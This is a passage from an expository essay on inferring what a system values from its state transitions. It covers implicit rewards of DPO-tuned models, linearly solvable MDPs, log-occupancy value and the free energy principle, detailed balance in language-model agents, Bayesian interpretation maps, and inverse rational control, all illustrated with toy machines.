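On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, the implicit reward of a Llama model fine-tuned with DPO also scored low. It ranked 55.4 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 70.0 per cent for an explicit reward model of the same size. The two models were trained differently, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the formula than Razin and colleagues' experiments.

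An implicit reward can also favour outcomes that the model never produces. Razin and colleagues trained a model to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward identified the correct routes 99 per cent of the time on new networks, but the model could not generate any. Its probability of producing a correct route had risen relative to the baseline's, which was close to zero.

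Such tiny probabilities can also distort the scores. Christian and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma model to answer with one of ten words, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and tried to recover the words from the change in probabilities. The raw log-ratio did not rank all ten at the top, because it can give a high score to a token whose probability rose from one in a trillion to one in a billion. Multiplying the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models recovered all ten, but this product is no longer the reward for which the fine-tuned model is optimal.

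The most encouraging evidence comes from Hamidieh and colleagues, who fine-tuned copies of a small language model on different rewards and used the copies' log-ratios to predict the effect of training on a new reward. They scored a small sample of responses with the new reward, found the weighted sum of log-ratios that best matched the scores, and combined the existing models using the same weights. They then trained a model on the new reward to test the prediction.

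The predictions were good when the new reward was a weighted sum of old ones. For a reward that mixed correctness and response length in mathematics, the combined model's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the trained model's, and its average length was within 15 tokens. For other new rewards, the quality of the predictions depended on how well the old log-ratios could reproduce the new scores. Only 3 predictions failed badly in the 23 cases where the log-ratios reproduced the scores reasonably well, compared with 15 in the other 27.

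The implicit reward may differ from the reward used in training. In the same study, across 20 models with different training rewards, the log-ratios varied in only about half as many independent directions as the rewards did, so some differences between rewards left little trace in the models' behaviour. Training may also stop before it reaches the optimum, or use no KL penalty. In either case, the implicit reward is the one that would make the finished model optimal, even if the developers used a different reward.

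### A baseline for activations

Baselines of all these kinds are hard to find for the activations inside a single network. A worm's body still moves when the worm stops steering, but a network's activations change only because of its weights and inputs, so removing the weights leaves no uncontrolled network to observe.

In a transformer, the standard design for language models, the closest thing to inertia is that each layer adds its output to the activations it receives, so a layer with no output would pass them on unchanged. But if the baseline never changes the activations, any actual change makes the KL divergence from it infinite. We would have to add noise to the baseline, and the amount of noise would set the size of the values, as it did for the worms. A uniform baseline would make the values depend on how an analyst grouped the activations.

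An experimenter could also disable the part of the network that seems to be in control and record what the rest does. This may not work, because the rest may contain another controller. Without their AFD neurons, the worms headed for the cold instead of drifting along by inertia, which looks like another preference.

An earlier version of the same network is probably the best baseline, because researchers can run it and measure its transitions. The inferred values describe what later training changed, as long as the same internal states exist in both versions. This is easy to ensure when the states are texts, but a pattern of activations may play a different role after training.

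Even then, the LMDP may not fit. If we take Harrasse and colleagues' Llama model before reasoning training as the baseline, its probability of staying in the same state rises from 0.70 to 0.82 after training, which adds 0.67 to the log-odds of staying. If this increase is about the same in every state, the transitions out of state A imply that A is worth 0.67 more than B, and the transitions out of B imply the reverse. This pattern requires a reward for staying in the same state, which an LMDP does not allow because its reward depends only on the state.

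## Reading value from long-run occupancy and potential functions

Another proposal doesn't need the baseline. It assumes that a system values the states it settles into, so the engineer only has to observe how often each light is on.

### Value as the log of occupancy

Friston and Ao (2011), in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, start from the fact that living things keep to a small part of the range of states that are physically possible. A fish stays in water, for example, and an animal's temperature stays within limits. Over a long enough period, the fraction of time that the animal spends in each state is roughly constant. Let d(i) be this long-run occupancy of state i. Friston and Ao define the value of the state as

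V(i) = log d(i).

In information theory, the surprise of an event is minus the log of its probability, so value here is the negative of surprise. For example, a fish out of water is in a surprising state, which therefore has low value.

Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?*, interpret the same formula in Bayesian terms. In Bayesian statistics, the evidence for a model is the probability that the model assigns to the data. If we treat an animal as a model of the sensations that such an animal usually has, then the log probability of a sensation is log evidence for the model, which they call value. They write that the long-run distribution gives this value "directly, without reference to cost".

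This reverses the usual explanation in reinforcement learning, where an agent goes to a state because the state is valuable. *The anatomy of choice*, another paper from the same research programme, calls the value of a state "a consequence of behaviour producing that state, not its cause".

The three-state machine spends its time in states 1, 2 and 3 in the ratio 1:6:8, so its log-occupancy values are 0, 1.79 and 2.08. With the engineer's baseline, the LMDP gave 0, 0.69 and 1.39. The order is the same, but log-occupancy puts states 2 and 3 much closer together than states 1 and 2.

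Log occupancy can also be a value function in the ordinary sense of expected future reward. Friston and Ao show how to find the costs that would make it one, and for a machine with separate states and no discounting, the corresponding reward is

r(i) = V(i) − Σⱼ u(j|i) V(j).

For the three-state machine, this gives rewards of −1.19, 0.07 and 0.10. But, as before, any other V would also have some reward that fits it, so this is no reason to prefer log occupancy.

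The engineer is also applying Friston and Ao's formula to a different kind of state, the agent's internal states. The states in their distribution describe the agent's body and its immediate surroundings, and Friston and Ao treat internal states as representations of these.

### Climbing and circling

Friston and Ao work mostly with continuous states, where the marble in the bowl is a good example. Suppose that something keeps shaking the bowl, and that a marble at distance x from the bottom moves back toward it at an average speed of kx. In the long run its position follows a bell curve with variance Γ/k, where Γ measures the strength of the shaking. Leaving out a constant, the log of this curve is

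V(x) = −kx²/(2Γ).

The slope of V is −kx/Γ, and multiplying it by Γ gives −kx, the marble's average velocity. So, on average, the marble climbs its value function at a speed proportional to the slope.

With more than one dimension, the marble can also go round the bowl. Friston and Ao write the average motion f as

f = (Γ + Q)∇V,

where ∇V points in the direction in which V rises fastest. The first part, Γ∇V, climbs toward higher value and offsets the spreading caused by the noise. Q is an antisymmetric matrix, which means that swapping its rows and columns reverses its sign, and its effect is to turn ∇V sideways. The second part, Q∇V, therefore moves along the contours of equal value. If someone stirs the marble round a circular bowl, it will still spend the same fraction of its time at each distance from the bottom.

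By this definition, the marble values the bottom of the bowl. Friston and Ao say that their decomposition covers any system with a steady state, and many such systems don't want anything. The size of the values also depends partly on noise. If we shake the bowl half as hard, all the differences in value double, although the pull toward the bottom stays the same.

### Why the two sets of values differ

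We can work out exactly how log occupancy is related to the LMDP values if the baseline obeys *detailed balance*. This means that in the long run every transition is as frequent as its reverse:

d₀(i) p(j|i) = d₀(j) p(i|j),

where d₀ is the long-run occupancy without control. The engineer's baseline has this property. It spends a quarter of its time in state 1, half in state 2 and a quarter in state 3, so moves from state 1 to state 2 make up ¼ × ½ = 1/8 of all steps, and moves from state 2 to state 1 make up ½ × ¼ = 1/8.

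Recall that an LMDP agent's transition probabilities are u(j|i) = p(j|i) z(j)/G(i). Let us guess that the occupancy under control is proportional to d₀(i) z(i) G(i). The frequency of moves from i to j is then proportional to

d₀(i) z(i) G(i) × p(j|i) z(j)/G(i) = d₀(i) p(j|i) z(i) z(j).

Because the baseline obeys detailed balance, the traffic from i to j equals the traffic from j to i, so the occupancy stays constant and the guess is right. For the three-state machine, the baseline occupancies are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 1, the desirabilities are 1, 2 and 4, and the G(i) are 3/2, 9/4 and 3. Multiplying the three values for each state gives long-run occupancies in the ratio 3/2 : 9 : 12, or 1 : 6 : 8.

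Taking logs, and using the LMDP's linear equation to replace G, we get

log d(i) = log d₀(i) + 2V(i) + q(i) + a constant,

where q is the state cost. Log occupancy therefore mixes the value of a state with its cost and with how common the state would be anyway.

The last of these is the most serious problem. If the engineer's machine stopped exerting any control, it would spend half its time in state 2, and its log-occupancy values would be 0, 0.69 and 0. The machine would seem to value state 2, but it would be there so often only because it can enter state 2 from both sides. The colleague who thought the machine was struggling to get out of state 3 would also see the same occupancies as the engineer.

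The proposal also implicitly assumes a baseline. Using the formula from the previous section with z = 1, 6 and 8, we can work out which baseline would make 0, 1.79 and 2.08 the correct LMDP values. Under that baseline, the machine without control would spend 54 per cent of its time in state 1, 29 per cent in state 2 and 17 per cent in state 3. The engineer has no particular reason to believe this about her machine.

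Like the uniform baseline, log occupancy depends on what we count as one state. If state 3 is really two equally used lights, each is on 4/15 of the time, and state 2, at 6/15, becomes the most valuable state. With continuous states, log occupancy also depends on the scale of measurement. For example, replacing a quantity with its logarithm can move the peak of its distribution.

The period over which we measure occupancy also matters. Suppose the machine has a one-in-a-million chance each second of breaking down for good. It will last about twelve days on average, and its occupancies until then will be almost exactly 1 : 6 : 8. But in the long run it spends all its time broken, so "broken" would be the only state with any value. Friston and Ao avoid this conclusion by requiring occupancy to be constant only over a suitably long time, which is reasonable for an animal. But someone then has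 to decide which changes count as the end of the agent, because the transition matrix doesn't determine which ones do.

### A machine that goes in circles

A different machine has three states arranged in a ring. At each step it moves clockwise with probability 0.8 and anticlockwise with probability 0.2. It has an obvious direction, but it spends a third of its time in each state, so all three log-occupancy values are the same. A machine that moved each way with equal probability would have the same values.

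The ring does not obey detailed balance. If we multiply the detailed-balance equations around a loop, the occupancies cancel, so the product of the clockwise probabilities must equal the product of the anticlockwise ones. Here the products are 0.8³ = 0.512 and 0.2³ = 0.008, so a full clockwise lap is 64 times as likely as the reverse. The original three-state machine satisfies this condition automatically because it never moves directly between states 1 and 3, and so has no loop.

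Friston and Ao acknowledge that value does not fully specify a policy unless the flow has detailed balance, and that a full specification also requires Q. Even value and Q together are not enough for a marble driven steadily round a circular track. V is flat, so ∇V is zero and so is (Γ + Q)∇V for every Q, but the marble keeps moving. We would need a separate term for the circulation.

Friston and Ao illustrate the general problem with a car that has to park partway up a hill but is too weak to drive straight there, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. They give the car a prior belief rather than a value function to climb. The belief is that friction is negative everywhere except at the target, and the car acts to make its motion match this belief. It therefore speeds up and explores until it reaches the target, where strong friction holds it.

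They also say that optimal control can only account for agents that would ideally come to rest. This is true if the agent has to move straight up its value function, but a Markov decision process has no such restriction. An agent that receives a reward of 1 for every clockwise move will go round the ring for as long as it can. Its three states have equal value because they all offer the same future rewards. The log-occupancy values are therefore correct, but they don't show what the agent is rewarded for.

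The LMDP works somewhat better for the ring, because the transitions can at least show that the model doesn't fit. If the baseline moves each way half the time, the transitions out of state 1 imply that state 2 is four times as desirable as state 3. Those out of state 2 imply that state 3 is four times as desirable as state 1, and those out of state 3 that state 1 is four times as desirable as state 2. No set of values can satisfy all three, so the engineer would know that something was wrong. If she looked only at occupancy, she would infer three equal values and have no sign of the problem.

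In *Broken detailed balance and entropy production in the human brain*, Lynn, Cornblath and colleagues (2020) used whole-brain imaging to measure how far brain activity departs from detailed balance. Their measure, entropy production, is the average log-ratio of each transition's frequency to that of its reverse. It is zero under detailed balance and 0.83 per step for the ring. They found that the brain nearly obeys detailed balance at rest but strongly breaks it during physically and mentally demanding tasks. Log occupancy is therefore likely to miss more about brain activity during such tasks than at rest.

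### A potential for language-model agents

If detailed balance does hold, we can find the log-occupancy values without waiting for a steady state. Rearranging the equation gives

log [u(j|i)/u(i|j)] = log d(j) − log d(i),

so each pair of opposite transition probabilities gives a difference in value. Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, used this relation to look for a hidden ordering in what language models write. Their states are the outputs of an agent, such as a word or a formula, which the agent puts into its next prompt. They did not look at activations.

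Song and colleagues describe the ordering by a potential φ, which is lower for states that the agent tends to move toward, so it corresponds to minus V. They choose φ to minimise

Σ u(j|i) exp([φ(j) − φ(i)]/2),

where the sum runs over all transitions. Each move to a higher potential adds a large term and each move to a lower one a small term, so the best φ puts the states in an order that the agent mostly descends. The expression is convex, so it has no false minima. If detailed balance holds exactly, the minimum is minus log occupancy. For the three-state machine it is 0, −1.79 and −2.08, and for the ring it is flat.

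In the first task, a model receives a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1, B = 2 and so on) and must produce another such word. Each of three models made 20,000 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only 5 different valid words and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13, while GPT-5 Nano produced 645. Claude went from PERSONAL to ATTITUDE on all 3,500 recorded attempts, but from ATTITUDE to PERSONAL on only 31 of 3,542. The natural log of the ratio of these two rates is 4.7, so PERSONAL is 4.7 higher in potential than ATTITUDE.

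ATTITUDE has the lowest potential of any state. In a separate experiment with 100 starting words, 89 of Claude's chains and 99 of Gemini's reached it within ten steps. But on 98 per cent of its attempts from ATTITUDE, Claude failed by producing an invalid word or repeating ATTITUDE. So Claude could hardly do the task from the state with the best potential.

Because GPT-5 Nano produced a wider range of words, Song and colleagues could test its transitions for circulation. They found 140 triplets of words with measured transitions between every pair, and multiplied the transition probabilities around each triplet in both directions. The two products agreed within measurement error, whereas those for the ring differ by a factor of 64.

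In the second, more realistic task, an agent built from several language models proposed mathematical formulas to fit a dataset, and each formula was a state. The researchers recorded 50,228 transitions among 7,484 formulas and fitted a potential to them. For pairs of formulas with transitions in both directions, the log-ratio of the two transition probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the difference in potential.

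The researchers fitted the potential to the same transitions, so a high correlation is unsurprising on its own. They therefore calculated two comparison figures for each task. For the first, they sent the transitions to random states and fitted the potential again. For the second, they simulated the same amount of data from a system that obeys detailed balance exactly.

| Agent | Correlation | Random destinations | Exact detailed balance |
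|---|---|---|---|
| Formula fitting, several models | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Words adding up to 100, GPT-5 Nano | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words starting with S, Qwen2.5 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Meaningless states, GPT-5 Nano | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Meaningless states, Qwen2.5 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

In the last two rows, the states were strings of random integers, and the model's guess at the next integer became the seed for the next string. These agents were much further from detailed balance than the others, which is good evidence that the result for words and formulas does not come from the fitting method alone. The table also shows that detailed balance is only approximate, especially for the five-letter words.

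The formula-fitting result has limited coverage. The correlation uses 1,317 pairs of formulas and leaves out another 18,935 for which the researchers saw a transition in only one direction. A system with strong one-way circulation would produce many such pairs. Song and colleagues found that most of these pairs were compatible with the fitted potential, but this is a weak check because most of them rest on a single observed transition.

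The researchers also ran a 4,000-round automated search for an explicit formula for the potential. The best one had 49 parameters and depended on features such as a formula's complexity and whether its syntax was valid. Of the 9,769 transitions with an estimated probability above 5 per cent, 69.56 per cent lowered this potential, 25.83 per cent raised it and the rest left it unchanged. The potential therefore captures a real tendency, but one with many exceptions.

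Song and colleagues suggest that the potential may express something like how far the model perceives a state to be from the goal. I think the data support a weaker conclusion. Suppose that a model has favourite words and also tends to pick words similar to the one in its prompt, so that

u(j|i) = w(j) s(i,j)/N(i),

where w(j) is the popularity of word j, s(i,j) is a similarity that is the same in both directions, and N(i) makes the probabilities sum to 1. This has the same form as the LMDP rule, and the same argument shows that it obeys detailed balance exactly. The occupancy of word i is proportional to w(i) N(i). A model could therefore have a potential simply because some words come up more easily than others, without any estimate of how good they are. Song and colleagues themselves point out that the formulas with low potential did not necessarily fit the data better.

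For the word task, they also compared the fitted potential with minus the log of the long-run occupancy, calculated from the transition matrix. The correlation was 0.97 after they grouped the words by potential. The two methods thus give nearly the same answer here, and the potential leaves out the same information about control that log occupancy does.

Other language-model loops may have no steady state to measure. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model's text can reach an equilibrium, repeat periodically, diverge, or wander at random when the model rewrites it again and again. In the last two cases, long-run occupancy may not exist.

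### The steady-state argument and its critics

Friston and Ao's definition of value is part of a larger theory, the free energy principle. According to this theory, we can describe anything that persists and has a suitable boundary with its surroundings as if it were inferring the state of those surroundings and acting to confirm its expectations. If this were right, the engineer could observe that the machine is usually in state 3 and conclude that it acts as if it expects to be there.

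Besides a steady state, the argument requires a *Markov blanket*, a set of boundary states. Once these are known, knowing the internal states adds no information about the external states. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) gives the example of vision, in which an object's position is the external state, light on the retina is the blanket, and activity in the visual cortex is the internal state.

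Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found gaps in the mathematics. Published versions of the theory had used two different definitions of the blanket. One requires that the inside and the outside do not influence each other directly, and the other that they are statistically independent in the steady state, given the blanket. They prove by counterexample that neither definition implies the other. For example, the first can hold without the second in a thermostat, whose memory may contain traces of earlier sensor readings that help to predict the room's temperature now, even if we know the current reading.

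They also show that the theory's central lemma, which rewrites the motion of the internal states as inference, is false as originally stated. They point out that the flow decomposition with constant Γ and Q is generally only approximate for nonlinear systems, and that its derivation assumes a particular kind of noise.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (2021) that some of these observations were correct but that none refuted the theory. They agreed that the two definitions are independent, and said that the principle applies only where both hold, which early versions had not made explicit. They gave conditions on Q that guarantee both hold. They also accepted that the inference appears only when averaged over many occasions with the same blanket state.

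Both concessions affect how widely the free energy principle applies. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) tested its requirements on linear systems with weak connections, the simplest that could meet them. The blanket and the conditions on Q held together only for a narrow range of parameters. These systems needed a symmetry between perception and action that living things generally lack.

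Aguilera and colleagues also argue that we can learn little about what a system will do from its average motion. The average is over all the histories that could have led to the present blanket state, but what happens next depends on the actual history. They compare this to the claim that organisms maximise their fitness on average, from which we cannot predict the behaviour of any one organism.

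The dispute then turned to how common Markov blankets are. In *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, Heins and Da Costa (2022) derived the exact conditions under which a sparsely connected system has one, for steady states that follow a bell curve. They left open whether realistic systems meet these conditions. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) argues that blankets are rare in small systems but ubiquitous in large, sparsely connected ones, which would include most physical systems. If so, a machine with three states is unlikely to have a blanket, and a large neural network would be more likely to have one only if its connections were sparse enough.

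The results are less encouraging in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* (2026), which tested the idea in a simulated chemical reaction whose spots grow and divide a little like cells. By several methods, the spot's boundary did not make the inside independent of the outside. Only a much thicker layer, extending about one spot radius into the surroundings, did so. This is one artificial system, but it is the sort of self-maintaining object the theory is supposed to describe.

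These criticisms don't affect the calculation of log occupancy, which needs only a steady state. They concern the further step of treating occupancy as a sign of expectation or inference. Some current work still starts from the steady state and the flow decomposition, including *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026), which applies the theory to engineering. Another version of the theory, in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), drops the steady state. It assigns probabilities to whole paths instead of single states, so it makes no assumption about where the system settles.

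That makes the theory more general, but it also removes the long-run distribution whose logarithm was supposed to be the value. In the three-state machine, the surprise of going from state 1 to state 2 and then to state 3 is −log(2/3 × 4/9), or 1.22. The engineer can calculate the surprise of any path by multiplying the transition probabilities in her records and taking the negative logarithm, but this adds nothing to the data she started with.

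## When internal states can be read as beliefs and goals

An internal state may stand for a belief about the outside world, instead of something the machine might want to be in, which is how we have treated it so far. A transition may then only record that the machine has learned something.

Suppose the engineer finds a second machine, which sorts parcels on a conveyor belt. Its light is white while it scans a parcel. The light then turns green before the machine pushes the parcel left, or blue before it pushes the parcel right, and turns white again for the next parcel. In her log, green follows white 80 per cent of the time and blue follows it 20 per cent of the time.

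If the engineer assumes that an uncontrolled machine would go to green and blue equally often, an LMDP fits this log exactly, and green is worth log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, more than blue. But perhaps four parcels in five belong on the left, and the green light means that the scanner has just found one of them. The machine may then have no preference between green and blue. If someone sent it mostly right-hand parcels, blue would become more common and the LMDP would give the opposite preference, although nothing in the machine had changed.

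*Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network* treats a network's transitions as the pursuit of reward. For a network with no external input, it derives a reward for each pattern of activity from the network's own dynamics. The reward is high if each neuron's state is more likely given the states of the other neurons than it is overall. Because the network receives no information about the outside world, learning is not a serious alternative explanation for its transitions. The method also covers networks with external input, where some transitions could be responses to new information.

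### Interpretation maps

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, give a condition for when an internal state can stand for a belief. Their machine receives an input s at each step and goes from state i to state j with probability u(j|i,s). To interpret it, an observer chooses three things:

- a set of hidden states h, which are the possible conditions of the outside world;
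- a model κ(h′,s|h), the probability that the hidden state changes from h to h′ and produces the input s;
- an interpretation map ψ(h|i), the probability of h that the observer attributes to the machine when it is in state i.

The interpretation is consistent if these beliefs follow Bayes' rule. Whenever the machine can go from i to j on receiving s, we need

ψ(h′|j) = Σₕ ψ(h|i) κ(h′,s|h) / P(s|i),

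where P(s|i) is how likely the machine in state i supposedly thinks the input s is. (It is the sum of the numerator over all h′. If it is zero, the machine has received an input it thought impossible, and its next belief can be anything.)

One of their examples is a machine that receives the results of coin tosses and stores only the number of heads minus the number of tails. Suppose the coin is one of two kinds, which land heads 75 per cent and 25 per cent of the time. We can then read a lead of k heads as a belief that the coin is the first kind with probability 3ᵏ/(1 + 3ᵏ). For a lead of one, this probability is 3/4. By Bayes' rule, another head should raise it to (3/4 × 3/4)/(3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4) = 9/10, which matches the formula for k = 2.

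We could equally suppose that one coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. A lead of one head then means a belief of 9/10, and the updates are just as consistent. The machine is the same in both cases, so its transitions do not determine how confident it is.

Virgo and colleagues point out that, for a machine with finitely many states, the condition depends only on which transitions are possible, not on the probabilities in the engineer's log, which every earlier method relied on. They also show that if every transition is possible on every input, all the states must stand for the same belief. This is because Bayes' rule gives a single updated belief for each input, and every possible next state must stand for that belief.

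This means that all three states of the original machine, as the engineer recorded it, must stand for the same belief, because her log contains no inputs and the machine can go from state 2 to any of the three. The sorter's green and blue lights would also have to stand for the same belief if she left out the scanner's signals. She can attribute different beliefs to different states only if she knows what inputs the machine was responding to.

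The condition is also sensitive to noise. If noise gives every transition even a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, only the trivial interpretation remains, however well the machine normally tracks the world. A theory of approximate beliefs would avoid this, but the 2021 definitions cover only exact Bayesian updating.

### Adding actions and goals

A machine that only updates beliefs has no goals. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) add goals by using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see the state of the world and has to act on its beliefs about it. A POMDP consists of hidden states h, actions a, signals s, a model κ(h′,s|h,a) that now depends on the action, a reward r(h,a) and a discount factor γ.

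The machine's inputs play the part of signals and its outputs the part of actions. Biehl and Virgo count the machine as solving the POMDP if two conditions hold:

1. The interpretation map obeys the consistency condition, with κ(h′,s|h,a) in place of κ(h′,s|h) and the machine's output in state i as the action a.
2. In every state, the machine's output is the optimal action for the belief attributed to that state.

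The hidden states and rewards are part of the interpretation. They need not exist in the machine or anywhere else, and the machine never receives the rewards.

We can check both conditions for the sorter, which works like this:

| Light | Output | Next light after signal 1 | Next light after signal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | scan | green | blue |
| Green | push left | white | white |
| Blue | push right | white | white |

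Let the hidden state be the side where the current parcel belongs. In the model, scanning gives signal 1 for a left-hand parcel and signal 2 for a right-hand one. A push brings a new parcel, which is equally likely to belong on either side, and the signal after a push is random noise. The reward is 1 for a correct push, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for scanning, and γ = 1/2.

Under the interpretation map, white means "equally likely to belong on either side", green means "certainly left" and blue means "certainly right". Starting from white, signal 1 has probability ½ averaged over the two kinds of parcel, and only left-hand parcels produce it. The updated belief is therefore "certainly left", which matches green. Signal 2 leads to blue in the same way. After a push, neither signal carries information about the new parcel, so the belief should return to 50–50, and the light does return to white.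 The first condition therefore holds.

For the second, we need the value of each belief. Green and blue have the same value because the problem is symmetrical, so

V(white) = 0 + ½V(green)
V(green) = 1 + ½V(white).

The solution is V(white) = 2/3 and V(green) = V(blue) = 4/3. With the white light on, scanning is worth 2/3, which is more than pushing at random, which earns 0 on average and brings a new parcel worth ½ × 2/3, or 1/3. With the green light on, pushing left is worth 4/3, while scanning again would be worth 2/3 and pushing right would be worth −1 + 1/3, or −2/3. The sorter therefore solves this POMDP.

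The POMDP interpretation also gives a value function over the machine's internal states, because each state has the value of the belief it represents. This function disagrees with both earlier methods. It values green and blue equally, whereas the LMDP put green above blue. Log occupancy would make white the most valuable state, because the white light is on half the time, more than either of the others. Under the POMDP interpretation, white is the least valuable, because the machine does not yet know what to do with the parcel.

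### Several readings of one machine

In the model above, half the parcels belong on the left, but the real figure is 80 per cent. This is allowed because an interpretation only has to be consistent with the machine, not true of the world. If we required that the sorter believed the real figure, it would no longer be optimal. With the white light on, pushing left without scanning would earn an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, plus 1/3 for the next parcel. The total of 0.93 is more than the 0.67 from scanning.

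We can make the sorter optimal again by assuming a different goal. If the penalty for a wrong push is at least 2.33 instead of 1, scanning every parcel is worth the delay. So we get exactly the same machine whether the sorter underestimates how many parcels belong on the left or its penalty for mistakes is higher than we first assumed.

Another interpretation reverses both the belief and the goal. Suppose the green light means "certainly right", and the reward is 1 for each parcel pushed to the wrong side. Under this interpretation, the sorter is trying to missort parcels but misunderstands its scanner, so it sorts them correctly by accident. Its updates are still consistent and its actions still optimal. A reward that is always zero also fits the sorter's behaviour, as it fits any behaviour.

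Every deterministic machine can be interpreted as having beliefs and goals. We can imagine a world whose states are copies of the machine's own and change in response to the same signals. We then treat the machine as knowing exactly which state the world is in, and as being rewarded for taking the action it already takes in each state. This interpretation satisfies both conditions, but it only restates how the machine changes state and acts.

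Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a related result in which beliefs are sets of possibilities, without probabilities. If a deterministic machine can keep itself and its surroundings within some set of good states, an observer can always attribute consistent beliefs to it, and the machine will act as if it is keeping its goal satisfied. The theorem covers both a doorstop, whose single state stands for a single belief that never changes, and a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. The theorem does not determine where between these two an interpretation starts to be worth taking seriously.

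This theorem constrains goals less than beliefs. The goal attributed to each internal state only has to include everything the machine believes possible in that state, and it doesn't have to follow any update rule. For example, a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25°C also keeps it between 0 and 50°C, so we could attribute either goal to it.

Virgo and colleagues conclude that the choice of interpretation is partly up to the observer. Evidence from outside the machine can help. A designer's plans, or the fact that a company bought the machine to sort parcels, would count strongly against interpreting it as a saboteur.

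### Interpreting behaviour alone

An observer could also ignore the lights and look only at how the machine's outputs depend on its inputs. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) takes this approach, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* gives the proofs. The title refers to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal that we treat something as an agent when we explain its behaviour by assuming that it acts rationally on beliefs and desires.

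McGregor and colleagues combine the beliefs and the goal into a single imagined environment that occasionally produces a success. The agent may never learn whether it has succeeded. Attributing these beliefs and this goal to the machine is permissible if its behaviour maximises the probability of at least one success in that environment. The observer must know how the machine would respond to any sequence of inputs, which is far more than the engineer can learn by watching it.

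Even with this knowledge, every system has some permissible attribution. If success is impossible in the imagined environment, for instance, all behaviour is equally good. A stricter test would exclude such cases by requiring the system's behaviour to be the *only* optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that exactly the deterministic systems pass this test, so it doesn't distinguish agents from other things. A system that acts at random is a mixture of deterministic ones, and if the mixture is optimal, so is each of them. For a deterministic system, we can imagine an environment in which any departure from its actual behaviour makes success impossible.

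Their framework has its own rule for updating beliefs. Suppose an agent gains nothing from succeeding a second time. After one step, there is a 90 per cent chance that it has already succeeded, but it cannot tell whether it has. A second success would require action A, while a first would require action B. The agent should choose B, because only a first success has any value. It therefore acts as if it were certain that it has not yet succeeded, although this is probably false. An observer who inferred its beliefs from its behaviour in the ordinary way would conclude that it was badly misinformed.

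Because this approach ignores internal states, it gives the same results for any two machines with the same responses. Interpretation maps can distinguish between such machines, and they assign a value to each light on the panel, which is what the engineer wants. But to use them, she has to decide what each light stands for.

### Fitting beliefs and rewards together

When an animal behaves suboptimally, neuroscientists can't easily tell whether it has mistaken beliefs or unexpected preferences. Earlier methods had to assume either the beliefs or the preferences to infer the other, but *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) infers both at once. It assumes that the animal acts optimally according to its own model of the world, which may be wrong.

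Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse POMDP*, tested the idea on a simulated animal that looks for food in two boxes. In the animal's model, food appears in an empty box with probability 0.1 at each step and disappears from a full one with probability 0.01. If it believes with probability b that a box contains food, and does not look, its belief at the next step is

b′ = 0.1 + 0.89b.

Just after emptying a box, the agent is certain that the box is empty. Over the next three steps, the probability it assigns to food being inside rises to 0.10, 0.19 and 0.27, even if the agent sits still. Eventually food is likely enough to justify travelling to the box and pressing a button to open it.

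Wu and colleagues observed 5,000 steps of actions and sensory signals, but not the beliefs. They looked for the parameters that made the actions most probable, with the reward for food fixed at 1:

| | True | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that food appears (box 1, box 2) | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.12, 0.13 |
| Chance that food disappears (box 1, box 2) | 0.010, 0.010 | 0.008, 0.012 |
| Reward for waiting in the middle | 0.05 | 0.04 |
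| Cost of travelling | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Cost of pressing the button | 0.30 | 0.44 |

The estimates are fairly good, and Wu and colleagues attribute the errors to limited data. Two of the errors may partly offset each other, because expecting food to return sooner gives an animal a reason to press the button earlier, while finding pressing more effortful gives it a reason to wait.

The method can separate beliefs from rewards here because the researchers had only a few parameters to estimate. They already knew what the animal had beliefs about and which events could carry a reward. If the reward were unrestricted, the usual ambiguity about rewards would return even if the beliefs were known.

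Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, extended the approach to continuous movement. They trained a single neural network to act well under every combination of world model and rewards in a chosen family, then searched for the combination that best explained an agent's actions. They averaged over what the agent might have sensed, so they did not need to know what it had actually sensed. The method recovered the true parameters of simulated agents. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* uses a similar approach for people who follow a moving target with a cursor. It estimates how uncertain they are about the target's position, how much they want to avoid effort, and how their model of the target's motion differs from its actual motion.

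Other current work still explains animal behaviour through rewards. In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) inferred how the internal rewards of mice changed as they learned a labyrinth. But the mice were also learning where the paths led, so some of the change in their behaviour could have come from new beliefs.

The engineer could use inverse rational control on the parcel sorter if she recorded the scanner's signals and could list the plausible goals. The method would be harder to apply to a large neural network, whose activations might represent almost anything. Researchers can try to decode beliefs directly from the activations, as a later section describes.

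### Values in the division of possibilities

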